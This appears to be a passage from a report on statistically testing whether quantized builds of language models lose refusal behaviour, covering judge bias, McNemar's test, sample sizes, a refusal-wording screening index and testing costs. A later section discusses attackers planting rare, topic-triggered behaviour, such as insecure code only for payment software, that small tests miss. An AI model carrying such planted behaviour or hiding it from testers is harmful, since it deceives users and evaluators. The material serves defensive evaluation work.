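Suppose 20% of the replies from both the original and the quantized build are harmful. The judge never flags a harmless reply, but it catches 90% of the original's harmful replies and only 70% of the build's. The measured rates are then 18% and 14%, so the build looks 4 points safer. Dividing both rates by the original's 90% catch rate widens this false gap to 4.4 points, while dividing each by its own catch rate removes it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a more serious case, where using the same correction for two models' answers to biology questions produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

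Testing an 8-bit build shows how much the labels change when the weights have barely changed. If its refusal rate shifts clearly, the tester should look for a fault in the set-up before blaming 4-bit quantization. But 8-bit quantization can also affect a model. Kübler and colleagues tested an 8-bit build, again of Llama-3.3-70B, that lost 0.6 points of accuracy, which was too much to put down to chance. Running the original twice is a useful second check. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B twice, the score changed on 1.3% of benchmark questions, and different hardware or software changed it on 2.4% to 2.8%.

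The last check is a short test of general ability, which catches broken builds such as Kaya's GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B. The judge should also have a separate label for incoherent replies, so that gibberish counts as neither refusal nor compliance. This check does little to show which of several working builds is best. According to *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), Kullback–Leibler divergence stops tracking quality among builds that are already very close to the original.

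### Why only changed labels count

Suppose a tester gives 400 prompts to both versions and gets these invented results.

| | Build refuses | Build complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 190 | 42 |
| Original complies | 18 | 150 |

The original complies with 168 of the 400 prompts (42%) and the quantized build with 192 (48%), an increase of 6 points. The two versions agree on 340 prompts, which add equally to both totals, so only the other 60 are evidence of which version complies more.

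If quantization had no overall effect, each of those 60 labels would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would then occur only about 0.3% of the time, while one at least as uneven as 31 to 29 would occur about 90% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, published in 1947. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version that checks only for losses, but a safety test needs the two-sided version used here because a build can become either more or less cautious.

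Adding 400 plain requests that both versions always refuse would halve the shift to 3 points, but the evidence would still be 42 against 18. Prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance are therefore the most useful. Kübler and colleagues found similar questions in a knowledge benchmark by running the original model ten times with some randomness and dropping the questions whose score never changed. This shortened the benchmark by more than 40% but kept 86% of the changes that 4-bit quantization caused. A safety tester could do the same with refusals, but would have to report how they chose the prompts, because the shift on them would be larger than in ordinary use.

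### How many prompts are enough

The precision of the test depends on churn. If a share *c* of labels changes with no net direction, the 95% margin of error on the shift for *n* prompts is

margin = 1.96 × √(*c*/*n*)

With 15% churn, 400 prompts give a margin of error of 3.8 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 640. These figures assume that both versions answer the same prompts. If each version answered a different set of 400 and complied with about half, the margin would be 6.9 points.

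Small tests can mislead. Kaya first used only 150 prompts to test one control that should have behaved like the 4-bit build. The control shifted by 0.7 points and the build by 4.7. On all 562 prompts, the control shifted by 4.8 points and the build by 6.2.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that the two versions are equivalent, because it may simply have been too small. To show equivalence, Singh recommends choosing the largest acceptable shift, *m*, before the test. The build passes if the 90% interval for its shift lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. If the true shift is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is

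*n* = *c* × ((1.645 + 1.282)/*m*)²

With 15% churn, this comes to about 1,430 prompts for a limit of 3 points and 515 for a limit of 5. Singh's own formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives only a 60% chance of passing because it doesn't account for the fact that a build can fail on either side. The sample sizes in Singh's tables are therefore too small to give the stated 80% chance.

Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard, even for general ability. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a limit set in advance or the question-by-question results needed to check the claim. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. About seven in ten could neither detect a difference nor establish equivalence within 2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128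 of those the models still got different questions right.

### Screening builds by how they word refusals

Kadadekar proposes an index for deciding which builds need a full safety test. It compares four features of a build's refusals with those of its baseline:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, divided by the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings
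- their average length

The index scales the size of each change to between 0 and 1, weights it by how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals, and adds up the results. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk.

In Kadadekar's audit, the index flagged all ten dangerous builds (nine "hidden-danger" and one "near-hidden-danger") and put 23 of the 45 non-baseline builds in the low-risk group. The second feature alone, the number of different openings per refusal, caught nine of the ten and also put 23 builds in the low-risk group. With only ten dangerous builds, the index's true catch rate could be as low as 72%.

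The result is probably too optimistic, because Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds the index was tested on. Recalculating the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but Kadadekar kept the features and cutoff fixed. The index also flagged all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, which ran in different software from their baselines, so it may partly be detecting the software change. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index before using it elsewhere.

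It also saves little work, because the tester still has to collect the build's replies to harmful requests and could then count the refusals. Kadadekar classes a build as dangerous only if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points, so applying that cutoff directly would catch all ten dangerous builds.

### Why planted behaviour is harder to find

An attacker can make a planted behaviour much rarer than the shifts discussed so far. If it appears on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* prompts is

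1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A test with 400 prompts has a 33% chance of producing a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 1,000. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 prompts. The behaviour would change the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to detect by comparing the two models' rates.

Even 3,000 prompts are enough only if they resemble the ones that produce the behaviour. Suppose a quantized model writes insecure code only when someone asks for payment software. A set of harmful requests would never reveal this, however large. If a tester guessed the subject and their prompts produced the behaviour one time in ten, 29 prompts would be enough. The tester must also know what to look for in the replies, since a judge that only separates refusals from compliance won't detect a security flaw or a planted brand name.

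In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each prompt in a limited test is to produce a chosen behaviour, then use the highest probabilities to predict what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many prompts. This could help with a known danger, but testers must first specify the behaviour. Defences that bring a quantized model's outputs closer to the original's don't require this, so they suit planted behaviour better than testing does.

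### Choosing which builds to test

The computing needed to test small models is cheap. Kadadekar estimates that the safety runs took 35 GPU-hours to generate replies and 15 to judge them, or about one hour for each of the 51 builds. At the $0.77 an hour Kadadekar paid to rent a graphics card, the computing comes to less than a dollar per build.

At that price, testing one build from each of the 176,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in May 2026 would cost about $136,000, and the real cost would be higher because many models are larger and come in several builds. Checking the judge would be the bigger obstacle, since labelling just 100 replies per build would require people to read 17.6 million replies. A hub that tested everything would therefore have to rely on a judge that hadn't been checked for most builds. It could catch large accidental losses of refusal, even in obscure models, but would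 miss small shifts and most rare planted behaviours.

Testing only the most popular builds would leave enough money and time for longer tests and human labels, and would still protect many people. But it would miss faults in less popular builds and in an attacker's new upload.

Developers could also publish official quantized builds that they have tested themselves, since they already have the original, the correct template and a set of safety tests. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias. Testing very large models takes considerable computing time. Moonshot AI's kit for checking whether other companies run its Kimi models correctly takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. None of the kit's six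 checks measures refusal.

An official build protects only the people who use it. PromptLayer's *gpt-oss-20b-MXFP4-Q8* lists a community conversion of the smaller gpt-oss model with 508,000 downloads, and OpenAI's tests don't cover that file. An official build also wouldn't help if the developer were the attacker.

Accidental changes would probably be caught most efficiently if developers tested official builds in the most common formats and hubs tested the most popular conversions. Developers could make the hubs' work easier by publishing the label for each test prompt without the harmful replies, as Kaya did. Someone whose computer lacked the memory to run the original could then compare a build with it prompt by prompt, if they used the same template, software and judge.
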